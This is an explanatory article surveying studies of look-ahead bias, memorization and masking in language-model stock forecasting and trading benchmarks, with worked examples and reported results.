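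Limiting the prompt to documents from before the forecast doesn't remove this look-ahead bias, because the model learned the news together with later articles about what happened next. The bias also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give the example of classifying the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call the article optimistic, while a model that has also read about the 2008 crash might call it negative. Copying a sales figure from a report is much safer, since the right answer doesn't depend on later events.

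### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured GPT-4o's memory by asking it for past values, giving it only the name of the series and the date. The version they used had a training cutoff of October 2023. They compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for the following 17 months.

| Value requested | Average absolute error before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
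|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Quarterly GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

Recall was best for recent years and large companies. For 2016 to 2023, the average error on the S&P 500 was 0.03%, and the recalled values implied the right daily direction 98% of the time. In the decade before the cutoff, the average error on month-end share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Most analysts follow large companies, so a backtest against analysts is likely to cover the companies that models remember best.

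*Total Recall* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War but missed many short swings in GDP growth. Its GDP figures also mixed the first published estimates with later revisions, which a forecaster at the time would not have known.

A model that remembers an outcome doesn't always use that memory when asked for a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values of the S&P 500 and asked what the index closed at. It got the direction right on 80.8% of days before the cutoff. When they asked it to "forecast" the close from the same values, it was right on 48.5%, no better than chance. The change in wording removed nearly all sign of recall, so a model that fails one recall test may still have memorized the answer. And showing that a model remembers an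 outcome doesn't prove that a particular forecast came from memory.

### Telling the model to forget

Researchers often try to stop a model from using its memory of later events by giving it an instruction such as "use only information available before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in December 2010 and asking it for GDP growth in each quarter. When the limit appeared only in the system message, a standing instruction that developers place before the user's question, the model's figure was on the correct side of 2.5% for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010 and 97.6% of those before. Its score was 40% for quarters after its actual knowledge cutoff, though there were only six of them.

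The result depended on where the instruction appeared. When the user's question repeated the limit, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the remaining 13 right. A similar instruction was much less effective for daily stock prices. When the user's question told GPT-4o to use no information from after the previous day, it still got the direction of the S&P 500 right on 69.6% of days before its real cutoff, compared with 42.2% after it.

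The tester wants to know what the same model would have answered if its training had stopped in 2010, and even an instruction that lowers the score doesn't change the training. A correct answer could come from reasoning or memory, and a wrong one could be an honest mistake or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any answer from the instructed model is compatible with any answer from the model trained to 2010. The same holds for extra training meant to make a model forget, unless researchers can inspect what changed inside it. Some instruction may still work, but testers can't confirm that from scores alone.

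### Small samples after the cutoff

Forecasts about events after the cutoff avoid the problem, but there are usually few of them. Many studies therefore report a large historical test, add a small test after the cutoff, and conclude from similar scores that memory did not matter. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this conclusion is unjustified because the small test is too imprecise. When the historical sample is much larger, the standard error of the difference between the two scores, roughly the size of the error that chance alone produces, is about

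√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the accuracy after the cutoff and n is the number of forecasts after it.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 53%, and memory raises it to 60% on historical data. With 100 forecasts after the cutoff, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the 7-point gap only about 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the researcher would report no significant difference, even though memory accounted for 7 of the 10 points by which the model appeared to beat a coin toss.

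Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about 315 independent forecasts, and forecasts for 315 companies reporting in the same quarter would not be independent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a sample from after the cutoff should be the main result if it is large enough to be informative, and that a smaller one can't validate the historical test.

### A test for memory in the forecasts

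Gao and colleagues developed a way to check whether memory affects a particular set of historical forecasts. They first ask the model whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given date, with "unknown" as a third permitted answer and no news in the prompt. They then read the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Their measure of familiarity, which they call Lookahead Propensity, is

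familiarity = P(up) + P(down)

Familiarity is close to 1 when the model commits to a direction and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". In 2020, a year of heavy market coverage, Llama's average familiarity was about 0.88. In 2024, just after its training cutoff, familiarity was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 combinations of company and day.

The researchers separately show the model a headline and score its answer as +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. They then estimate a regression, a formula fitted to the data:

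next-day return = a + b × signal + c × familiarity + d × (signal × familiarity)

The last part is the interaction term. It allows the headline signal to predict returns better, or worse, on familiar days. These invented average returns show how it works, with the same number of cases in each row:

| Signal | Familiarity | Average next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| Good (+1) | 0 | +0.15% |
| Bad (−1) | 0 | −0.05% |
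| Good (+1) | 1 | +0.40% |
| Bad (−1) | 1 | −0.20% |

On unfamiliar days, the gap between good and bad news is 0.20 percentage points. The signal differs by two steps between them, so b is 0.10. On familiar days the gap is 0.60 points, or 0.30 per step. This equals b + d, so d is 0.20. The other two values are a = 0.05 and c = 0.05. A regression that left out familiarity would give 0.20 per step across all days, twice the effect on the days when the model recalls nothing.

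The real results had the same pattern. Gao and colleagues used 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. A one-step increase in Llama's signal was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher at zero familiarity and 0.30 points higher at full familiarity. Answers to the recall question also predicted returns without any headline, but only in the half of cases with higher familiarity.

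They repeated the test with 106,994 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, and had the model predict capital spending two quarters later. Memory had a smaller role than it did with headlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity strengthened the signal by about 12% of its overall effect, compared with 32% for headlines, and the interaction term only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = 2.01). Most investment or spending decisions by ordinary companies get far less coverage than daily share prices, so a model has less to memorize.

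Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024 and took this as confirmation that memory had caused the earlier interaction. This is weak evidence, because familiarity hardly varied that year and the regression had little chance of detecting an interaction. More usefully, the headline signal still predicted returns in 2024, by 0.44 percentage points per step. The earnings-call signal also still predicted spending, though less strongly than before the cutoff.

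Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, objected that the test's recall question differs from its headline question, so a model might know an outcome and not use it, or remember it only when it sees the headline. Another objection is that days familiar to the model tend to involve large companies and crises, when news may move prices differently for reasons unrelated to memory. Asking the model about the wrong date or company would help check this.

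The test can also miss perfect memory. If a model's forecasts are unbiased on unfamiliar days, returns rise one for one with them on average. If the model repeats the actual returns on familiar days, returns again rise one for one with its forecasts, so the interaction d is zero. A zero therefore does not rule out memory, although a positive interaction is evidence of it.

### When knowledge of a company gets in the way

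Memory can also make a model's answers worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a neutral headline announcing that Google will report its 2019 third-quarter earnings tomorrow. A model that remembers the poor results may call the headline bad news, which is look-ahead bias. A model that remembers only that Google did well in 2019 may call it good news. Glasserman and Lin call this second error distraction, and it can come from knowledge of events before the headline as well as after it.

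Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 classify two large collections of headlines, both in their original form and with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They then simulated buying shares after good news and selling short after bad news. Within the model's training period, which ended in September 2021, the altered headlines produced higher returns, especially for large companies. Because knowing the next day's return should only help, they concluded that distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. After the cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall, which suggests that most of the distraction came from knowledge of later events.

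A historical test can therefore understate a model's ability to read news as well as overstate it. But hiding names also removes information. For earnings calls, *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that this loss was a bigger problem than look-ahead bias.

### Models trained only on earlier text

The cleanest historical test uses a model whose training stopped before the events it has to predict. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 100 billion tokens. To keep out later knowledge, the researchers built practice questions and answers from each year's documents, using only words from those documents and connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

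They then tested the models on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean version, the model from the previous year classified each year's headlines. In the other, the latest model classified all of them. They ran the same comparison on two other families of dated models, PIT-4B and ChronoGPT. The table gives the rise in next-day return, in basis points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the signal.

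| Model family | Only earlier text | Latest model for all years |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| ChronoGPT | 5.8 | 0.0 |

Without any later knowledge, DatedGPT kept about 86% of its predictive strength. This is good evidence that even a very small model can extract information from a headline before the share price fully reflects it. ChronoGPT was weak in both versions and gained nothing from later text.

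Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT. It comes from a regression on the clean signal and on the difference between the two signals, and does not measure how much memory added to the result. A second model with no memory of the future could also produce a positive figure, because two imperfect readings of a headline usually contain more information than one. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is easier to interpret, but better reading may explain part of it, since the 2024 model averaged 41.8 on general language tests and the 2013 model 39.4. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely explanation, partly because PIT's clean results were stable after 2014.

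The task was also much narrower than an analyst's job. The models labeled single headlines as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers checked the return one day later. The models did not forecast earnings or set target prices, and they were not tested against analysts. They are also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which have probably memorized more and certainly reason better, so the memory effect may be larger or smaller in those models.

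The trading results leave out costs as well. A portfolio that bought shares with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 in the clean version, about seven times the stock market's long-run ratio. It returned an average of 0.73% a day, but it replaced its holdings daily. If each purchase or sale cost 0.1%, a hypothetical figure that is modest for smaller companies, opening and closing both the long and short positions would cost 0.4% a day, more than half of the return.

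## Trading tests with company names and dates hidden

Training a separate model for each year keeps out later knowledge, but researchers have mostly done this with small models. To test a full-sized model on past markets, they can instead hide company names and dates. In a blind run, codes such as "asset_0006" replace the names and day numbers replace the dates, which should stop the model from recalling what happened next.

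Two experiments from 2026 used blind runs on trading agents, programs that give a language model market data, ask it what to buy or sell, and carry out its orders in a simulated market. Both experiments were stricter than much of the field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 tests of trading systems, of which 50 reported splitting their data in time order and 47 reported trading costs.

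### Ten models trading Chinese stocks on prices alone

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called KTD-FIN, short for Knowing-To-Doing Financial Benchmark. Ten models from ten companies each managed a portfolio of Chinese stocks from January 1, 2024 to April 10, 2026. Each model started with one million yuan and chose from the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, but could not sell short. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, with fees of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

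The agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures computed from them. Their six tools could, for example, rank stocks by recent return or compare several candidates, but none supplied news, accounts or analysts' reports. KTD-FIN therefore does not test reading company documents, which is a large part of an analyst's work.

The benchmark has four levels of masking:

| Level | Company | Date |
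|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real ticker | Real date |
| Stock-blind | Code name | Real date |
| Date-blind | Real ticker | Day number |
| Blinded | Code name | Day number |

Software between the model and the database translates the codes in both directions, so the tools' answers never contain a real ticker. Returns and volatility still come from the real prices. Each stock keeps its code throughout a run and gets a new one in the next. The main comparison of the ten models used only the blinded level. Zhu and colleagues tested all four levels on only one model, Step-3.5-Flash, made by the Chinese company Stepfun, where several of them work.

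To check whether the masking worked, the researchers showed the ten models masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date and asked them to name the company and the date. The best models named the right company on the first guess 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. With five guesses, the best score was 10.2%, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. No model got both the company (in five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) right more than 1.5% of the time.

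Zhu and colleagues call the remaining leakage negligible, which slightly understates it. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 placed the date within seven trading days in 16.0% of cases, about eight times the rate for random guessing. Knowing the date could be valuable because the CSI 300 rose 24.3% between September 9 and November 15, 2024, and a model that recognized those weeks could have profited by buying every stock. A trading agent also follows the same codes for over two years, which gives it more clues than one day's data. Still, GLM-5.1 finished ninth of the ten in the trading test, so there is no sign that recognizing dates made it money.

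### How the stated reasons changed

Every order had to include a short reason. When Step-3.5-Flash could see tickers, it bought Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power as a "defensive utility". The price data contained no information about what either company does, so these descriptions came from training. When both companies and dates were hidden, the model cited only returns, rankings, volatility and losses.

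The model gave stranger reasons when it saw code names with real dates. It wrote that one stock's "valuation is now elevated" and that another's "fundamental support remains strong". Such phrases are common in research notes, but the model had no earnings or accounts for any company and did not know which companies these were. Zhu and colleagues picked these examples from one model and don't say how often such claims appeared. The model's stated reasons also may not have produced its orders.

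One version of the task tested the effect of names more directly by giving Step-3.5-Flash a list of stocks without any price data. The model traded anyway when the list showed real tickers, and lost 0.16% in the median run. When code names replaced the tickers, it kept its money in cash, which is the sensible response to a list of meaningless codes.

Once the model had prices and tools, hiding names and dates hardly changed its results. Over periods of about 43 trading days, its median return was −2.11% with them visible and −1.83% with them hidden. Three other models did about one percentage point better when they could see them:

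| Model | Names and dates visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | −0.40% | −1.44% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 (ByteDance) | −2.97% | −4.07% |

Claude Opus 4.7 also traded more than three times as much in its blind runs. The extra point could come from remembered prices or from legitimate knowledge of the companies, and this comparison can't separate the two.

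### Returns against the index and trained programs

The CSI 300 gained 36.9% over the full test. Five of the ten models beat it in their blind runs. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus gained the most, at 85.3%, while Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 lost 24.2%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran eighteen factor models, which are statistical programs that learn to rank stocks, in this case from nine standard measures including past returns and volatility. The models learned from data up to 2022, with 2023 held back for checking. A fixed rule then built a portfolio from each model's 20 highest-ranked stocks. Fourteen of the eighteen beat the index. Their median return was about 55%, compared with 39% for the language models. The best factor model returned 86.6%, almost the same as Qwen, but its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen.

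The comparison was uneven because the language models had no training on this task, while people had designed the portfolio rule for the factor models. But an investor with only price data would have had little reason to choose a language model over a much cheaper program.

### Separating market, style and selection

A return of 85% doesn't show that a model picked good stocks. To find out where the returns came from, Zhu and colleagues split each stock's return into three parts:

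stock's return = market part + (style exposure × style return) + stock-specific part

The market part is the return common to all the stocks. A style is a trait that many stocks share, such as momentum (a price that has been rising for months). Exposure measures how strongly a stock has the trait compared with the average stock. The stock-specific part is the rest of the stock's return, and its weighted average across a portfolio is the selection component, or alpha.

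Take a market of four invented stocks. The average stock rises 20%, and each unit of momentum adds 15 percentage points.

| Stock | Momentum exposure | Market and style together | Actual return | Stock-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | 35% | 27% | −8 points |
| Q | +1 | 35% | 43% | +8 points |
| R | −1 | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| S | −1 | 5% | 2% | −3 points |

An agent puts 75% of its money in P and 25% in Q. It earns 0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 43% = 31%, which is 11 points more than the average stock, so it looks skilled. But the market contributed 20 points and momentum 15, while selection contributed 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 8 = −4 points. Dividing the money evenly between the two momentum stocks would have earned 35%, so the agent's preference for P over Q lowered its return by 4 points.

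Zhu and colleagues did this calculation with nine styles for every trading day and added up the results. All figures in the table are for blind runs. The first two columns of numbers show the total return and its difference from the index's return, and the last three show the split.

| Model | Return (%) | Minus index (points) | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +48.4 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
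| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +24.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +24.1 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +21.9 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +19.4 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | −15.1 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 | −28.7 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | −35.5 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
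| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | −40.5 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | −61.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

None of the ten models shows a meaningful gain from selection. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return but came sixth on selection. The bottom four models gained about as much from the market and from style as the top five did, but lost it through their choice of stocks. They also traded the most, buying and selling between 73 and 101 times the value of their portfolios each year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. At the benchmark's fees, that much trading costs roughly 7% to 10% a year. Even if the selection component included all of those fees, they would explain less than half of the selection losses for most of the four.

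The small differences near the top of the selection ranking mean little. The three components should add up to the portfolio's return, but for GPT-5.5 they total 36.9%, and the reported return is 61.3%. Some of the gap may arise because the returns are medians across runs and the components are averages, and because summing daily contributions leaves out compounding. Zhu and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of figures.

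The split also gave the agents little room to show skill. All nine styles come from prices and volumes, the only data the agents had. If an agent sensibly concluded from the price history that momentum stocks would do well, its gain counted as style. Only gains from patterns beyond the nine styles counted as selection, so a competent investor with the same data might also score close to zero on selection. The factor models used the same nine measures as inputs, and Zhu and colleagues don't publish a split of the models' returns, so readers can't tell whether the models selected stocks any better than the agents did.

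In *AI cannot pick stocks*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement (2026) drew a much broader conclusion. He presented the experiment as a test of how well models use public information and said it lasted 16 months, but it ran for about 27 months and the only public information in it was market data. The results are good evidence that these ten models could not pick stocks from price histories, but they provide little evidence about models that can read an annual report.

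### Trading before earnings and after bad news

The other experiment, Jackson Wang's *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), gave agents headlines as well as prices. Share prices usually adjust to news within minutes, too fast for an agent that trades the next morning to profit. Wang therefore tested two times when an agent might still profit: before an earnings announcement, whose date investors know in advance, and after bad news, when a price may have fallen too far. The tests used 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026 up to early November.

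For earnings, Wang used 598 announcements and a strict timing rule. Suppose a company reports on Thursday before the market opens. The agent decides at Tuesday's close, buys or sells short at Wednesday's open, and closes the position at Thursday's close. The schedule is the same if the company reports on Wednesday evening, because the price also reacts on Thursday. Deciding at Wednesday's close would be too late for the morning reports, because Thursday's opening price would already include the reaction. Each trade earned the stock's return minus that of the S&P 500, less a cost of 5 basis points for each purchase or sale.

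Wang compared two kinds of agent. The single-call agent read recent headlines and decided in one step. The staged agent worked in three steps:

1. Judge what the market expects, from headlines and prices.
2. Judge what the results of similar companies imply.
3. Decide whether to buy, sell short or stay out, using these two summaries and data on short selling.

The baselines included buying before every announcement, following the stock's recent direction, and following the share-price reactions of similar companies that had already reported. Another was a logistic regression on numerical versions of the agents' inputs. The table shows average results per announcement after costs, counting announcements an agent skipped as zero. The ranges cover four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

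| Method | Result (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Buy before every announcement | +18.1 |
| Follow the stock's 20-day direction | +6.3 |
| Follow similar companies | +5.8 |
| Logistic regression | +22.1 |
| Single-call agents, names visible | +4.2 to +19.7 |
| Single-call agents, blind | +0.9 to +11.3 |
| Staged agents, names visible | +5.7 to +16.2 |
| Staged agents, blind | −1.2 to +10.9 |

The agents mostly bought. Llama bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements in every version of the test, and 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's trades were purchases. Their results therefore tended to follow the results of always buying, which earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026. They predicted the direction of the price reaction correctly between 47.3% and 54.5% of the time. Splitting the decision into stages made no clear difference.

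Wang concludes that no agent beat the simple bets, but the data can't rule out a moderate advantage. After adjusting for market and style exposure, Gemini's staged agent beat buying every time by 2.9 basis points with names shown, with a 95% interval from −34.3 to +39.6. Counting skipped announcements as zero also makes a selective agent look weak. GPT-5.6 Luna's single-call agent made only 91 trades with names shown, so its 4.2 basis points per announcement come to about 28 per trade. In the blind version, the figure was about 6.

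The bad-news test covered 409 days on which a stock fell at least 3% after a bad headline. The agent decided at that day's close whether to buy. If it bought, it did so at the next open and held for 20 trading days. In this test, the staged agent used four model calls to describe the news, judge whether long-run earnings had changed, estimate how large a fall the news justified, and decide. The task tests investment judgment well because the right answer varied. Within 20 days, 47.0% of the stocks had regained at least half of the day's fall, but 31.2% had closed at least 10% below the next day's opening price.

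Gemini's staged agent gave the same answer nearly every time. When it could see names, it judged that 368 of the 385 falls it assessed were larger than the news justified, and it bought 96% of the 409 stocks. Buying all 409 beat the average of the 56 companies by 0.94 percentage points over 20 days, mostly because of 2020, and Gemini's purchases beat that average by 1.10 points. A buy recommendation that hardly depends on the news doesn't meet the definition of investment judgment, even when it makes money.

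Claude Haiku 4.5 was more selective, buying about half of the stocks when it saw names. Its purchases beat the average by 1.53 points with names and 0.38 without, but neither result was reliably different from buying everything. Wang also tested a rule that used no model and bought only after earnings news or analysts' comments. The rule, set before the agents were run, beat the average by 1.83 points, which was better than most agents did. Across three of the models, the stocks whose falls an agent called excessive did somewhat better afterwards than the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

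### What the names added

Wang ran every test both blind and with names, and asked GPT-5.6 Luna to predict how stocks would react to earnings announcements from the ticker and dates alone. The model predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Without headlines or prices, it was more accurate over the whole sample (57.9%) than any agent that had them.

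The score before the cutoff is far too high to be luck. The drop of 5.9 percentage points afterwards is less certain, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff and the standard error of the drop is about 4.8 points. The model's trading decisions are a clearer sign of memory. It traded on 173 announcements before the cutoff and on none after it.

The largest effect of names on an agent's returns also suggests that the model relied on memory. On announcements before its cutoff, Gemini's staged agent earned 32.6 basis points per announcement with names and 1.4 without. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 with names and did worse than it did without them. Names may also have made Gemini more optimistic, since it sold short 59 times with them and 126 times without. Optimism would have helped its returns in 2020 and hurt them in 2026, but probably by only a few basis points. For the other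 three models, names changed the staged agent's results by no more than about 6 basis points before the cutoff.

Showing company names also improved warnings of further falls in the 2020 crash. Wang scored these warnings by how often an agent gave a higher risk to a stock that fell another 10% than to one that did not, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini's staged agent scored 73% on the 2020 cases with names and 57% without. Ranking stocks by the size of the first day's fall scored 56% across all three years. Many investors wrote about which companies suffered most in spring 2020, and a model could easily have learned this from their writing.

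In continuous trading, names had a different effect, leading agents to buy more stock but not to choose it better. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) had six models trade the same 56 stocks over the same three years and compared 43 pairs of named and blind runs. With names, agents earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, and their returns moved more closely with the market in 38 of the 43 pairs. Across all 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha, and market and style exposure accounted for a median of 78% of the return.

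That benchmark also tested whether the headlines mattered by removing them or swapping them between stocks. The two tested models' returns fell by 0.3 points without headlines and by 2.2 points with swapped ones, but both drops could have been due to chance. Unlike KTD-FIN's agents, these had text to read, but the information in it did not measurably improve their trading.

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Its trading system hid company names and products, and returned 32.2% from January to August 2025, compared with 8.5% for an S&P 500 fund. The system's Sharpe ratio was 1.40, and the fund's was 0.64. The language model only scored the stocks. A separately trained network then compared them, and a trained trading policy decided how much of each to hold. The Sharpe ratio fell to 1.14 without the language model's scores and to 0.62 without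 the network's comparisons between stocks. The scores seem to have helped, but most of the advantage came from the other trained parts of the system. The system also did less well in steadily rising markets.

### What masking takes away

Hiding a company's name keeps a model from recalling the company's later share price, but it also removes background that an analyst rightly uses, such as the company's competitors, its debts and which of management's past promises came true. *Anonymization and Information Loss* gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of cost control at a very profitable technology company. The two announcements read the same once the name and number are hidden.

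The paper measured this loss on 2,488 earnings calls held after the models' training cutoff. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would be cut within a year. When it read the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation rise in its estimate was associated with a 6.1 percentage point higher chance of a cut. The increase was 4.7 or 4.9 points with masked transcripts, depending on the masking method, so masking removed about a fifth of the useful signal. Leaving in either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered most of that loss.

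Masking can also fail to hide the company. After a standard program replaced names, numbers and places in the transcripts, GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.9% of the companies. A stronger method, which also rewrote the text, reduced this to 9.0%. Long documents contain many clues, so a mask that works on KTD-FIN's price tables may not work on an annual report.

Knowledge of a company isn't always useful to a model. Glasserman and Lin found that it distracted GPT-3.5 when reading headlines, and they saw weak signs of the same problem for large companies even after the model's cutoff. Wang's results after the cutoff are also mixed. On events it could not have remembered, Gemini's single-call agent earned 12.4 basis points more per announcement with names than without, which suggests that some of the benefit of names is legitimate. After bad news, names improved Claude Haiku 4.5's purchases by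 2.43 percentage points and worsened Llama's by 4.17. The claim in Wang's title that the only edge came from memory is stronger than these results support.

A blind run is a good test of whether a model can work from the evidence it is given, but an unfair comparison with analysts who know the companies' names. If a model does worse in a blind run on old data, hiding the names and dates may have kept it from using its memory of the outcome, its background knowledge or both. Comparing blind and named runs on events after the model's training cutoff helps separate the two, because only background knowledge can help with those events.

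### Periods, stocks and models

KTD-FIN covers a single period of just over two years, in which the index rose by more than a third. Wang's three years include only one crash and one slow decline. Only 75 of the announcements and 53 of the bad-news falls came after every model's cutoff, too few to detect a small advantage. Chance also affects results within a single period. In Wang's continuous-trading benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. Each model in the earnings and bad-news tests ran only once.

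Both experiments used large companies, which may have fewer pricing mistakes than small ones because many investors follow them closely. Wang's 56 companies were still large in 2026, so the sample leaves out companies that collapsed after bad news, which makes buying after a fall look safer than it was. An equal investment in all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

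The results are also limited because neither experiment gave a leading model the filings and earnings calls that analysts read. KTD-FIN included some of the strongest models of spring 2026 but gave them no text. Wang supplied headlines, mostly to smaller and cheaper models such as Llama 3.2 3B, which failed to give a usable answer in 17% of its bad-news decisions.

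## Facts a model can find but does not use

A model that reads a whole annual report has far more evidence than one given only prices and headlines, but it may not use all of it. A common check is to ask the model factual questions, such as how much debt a company's lenders allow. A correct answer shows that the model can find the fact, but not that the fact affected its recommendation. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) measured the two separately. In long documents, its main model could describe a serious risk correctly and still give almost the same recommendation as it gave without the risk.

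### One paragraph in a growing document

Liu and Liu took the annual reports of twelve American companies and, for each company, wrote one paragraph about a risk with checkable amounts, such as the cost of settling a lawsuit. They discarded any risk that would have required changing another part of the report. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to substitute for the risk paragraph.

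The researchers condensed each report into a short filing, then extended it to 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. Using a complete annual report would have complicated the test because it contains other facts about the company, such as a large cash balance, that could reasonably make the risk less important. Unrelated text does not affect the risk's importance, so an ideal reader would respond to the risk the same way at every length.

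Liu and Liu call the size of the response marginal decision influence:

influence = decision with the risk paragraph − average decision with the five neutral paragraphs

For open models, the decision is measured by the probability that the model assigns to "sell" when it must choose between buy, hold and sell. Those probabilities aren't available for commercial models, so these models instead had to estimate the chance that the company would default within twelve months.

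Take an invented company with a covenant, a condition that a borrower must keep to. Its bank can demand repayment if debt exceeds 3.5 times annual operating profit, and the ratio is already 3.4. A model might assign these probabilities to "sell":

| Paragraph in the filing | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Neutral 1 | 27.5% | 24.0% |
| Neutral 2 | 28.2% | 24.4% |
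| Neutral 3 | 27.9% | 23.9% |
| Neutral 4 | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Neutral 5 | 27.8% | 24.0% |

The neutral versions average 28.0% in the short filing, so the covenant's influence is 3.0 percentage points. In the long filing they average 24.1%, so the influence is 0.2 points. The added text made this model's estimates more optimistic, as it did in the real experiment, but subtracting the neutral average removes that shift. With only one neutral paragraph, the short-filing result could have been anywhere from 2.4 to 3.5 points, depending on which one was used.

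Inserting any paragraph changes a model's answer slightly. To measure this noise, Liu and Liu inserted ten additional irrelevant paragraphs for each company and length. They tested retrieval in a separate conversation by asking the model what information the filing contained about the risk and checking the answer against a fixed key. Asking in the same conversation could have drawn the model's attention to the risk before it decided.

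### The response shrank while retrieval held

The main model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with nine billion parameters. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Investors would not normally use one, but the tools Liu and Liu needed to inspect the model's internal workings existed only for base versions. The table shows by how many percentage points the risk paragraph changed the probability of "sell" when the unrelated text came before the filing.

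| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | +3.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +4.7 | +1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +10.5 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +3.4 |

At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the risk changed the main model's answer no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Yet the model retrieved the risk correctly for all twelve companies at every length and never reported finding it in a neutral filing. The result did not depend on the wording of the investment question. When Liu and Liu asked whether a credit-rating downgrade was likely, the risk paragraph's influence fell from 4.9 points to 0.6 with the unrelated text placed after the filing.

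Each risk also came in seven degrees of severity, from nearly harmless to close to default. In short filings, the main model's average probability of "sell" rose by 23 percentage points from the mildest version to the worst. In the longest filings, it rose by only 4. The model still gave the more severe of two versions a higher probability of "sell" 79% of the time in the longest filings, compared with 93% in short ones and the 50% expected from guessing. It could still partly rank the risks by severity, but its recommendation hardly reflected how much worse one was than another, which is a failure of proportion under the definition of investment judgment used here.

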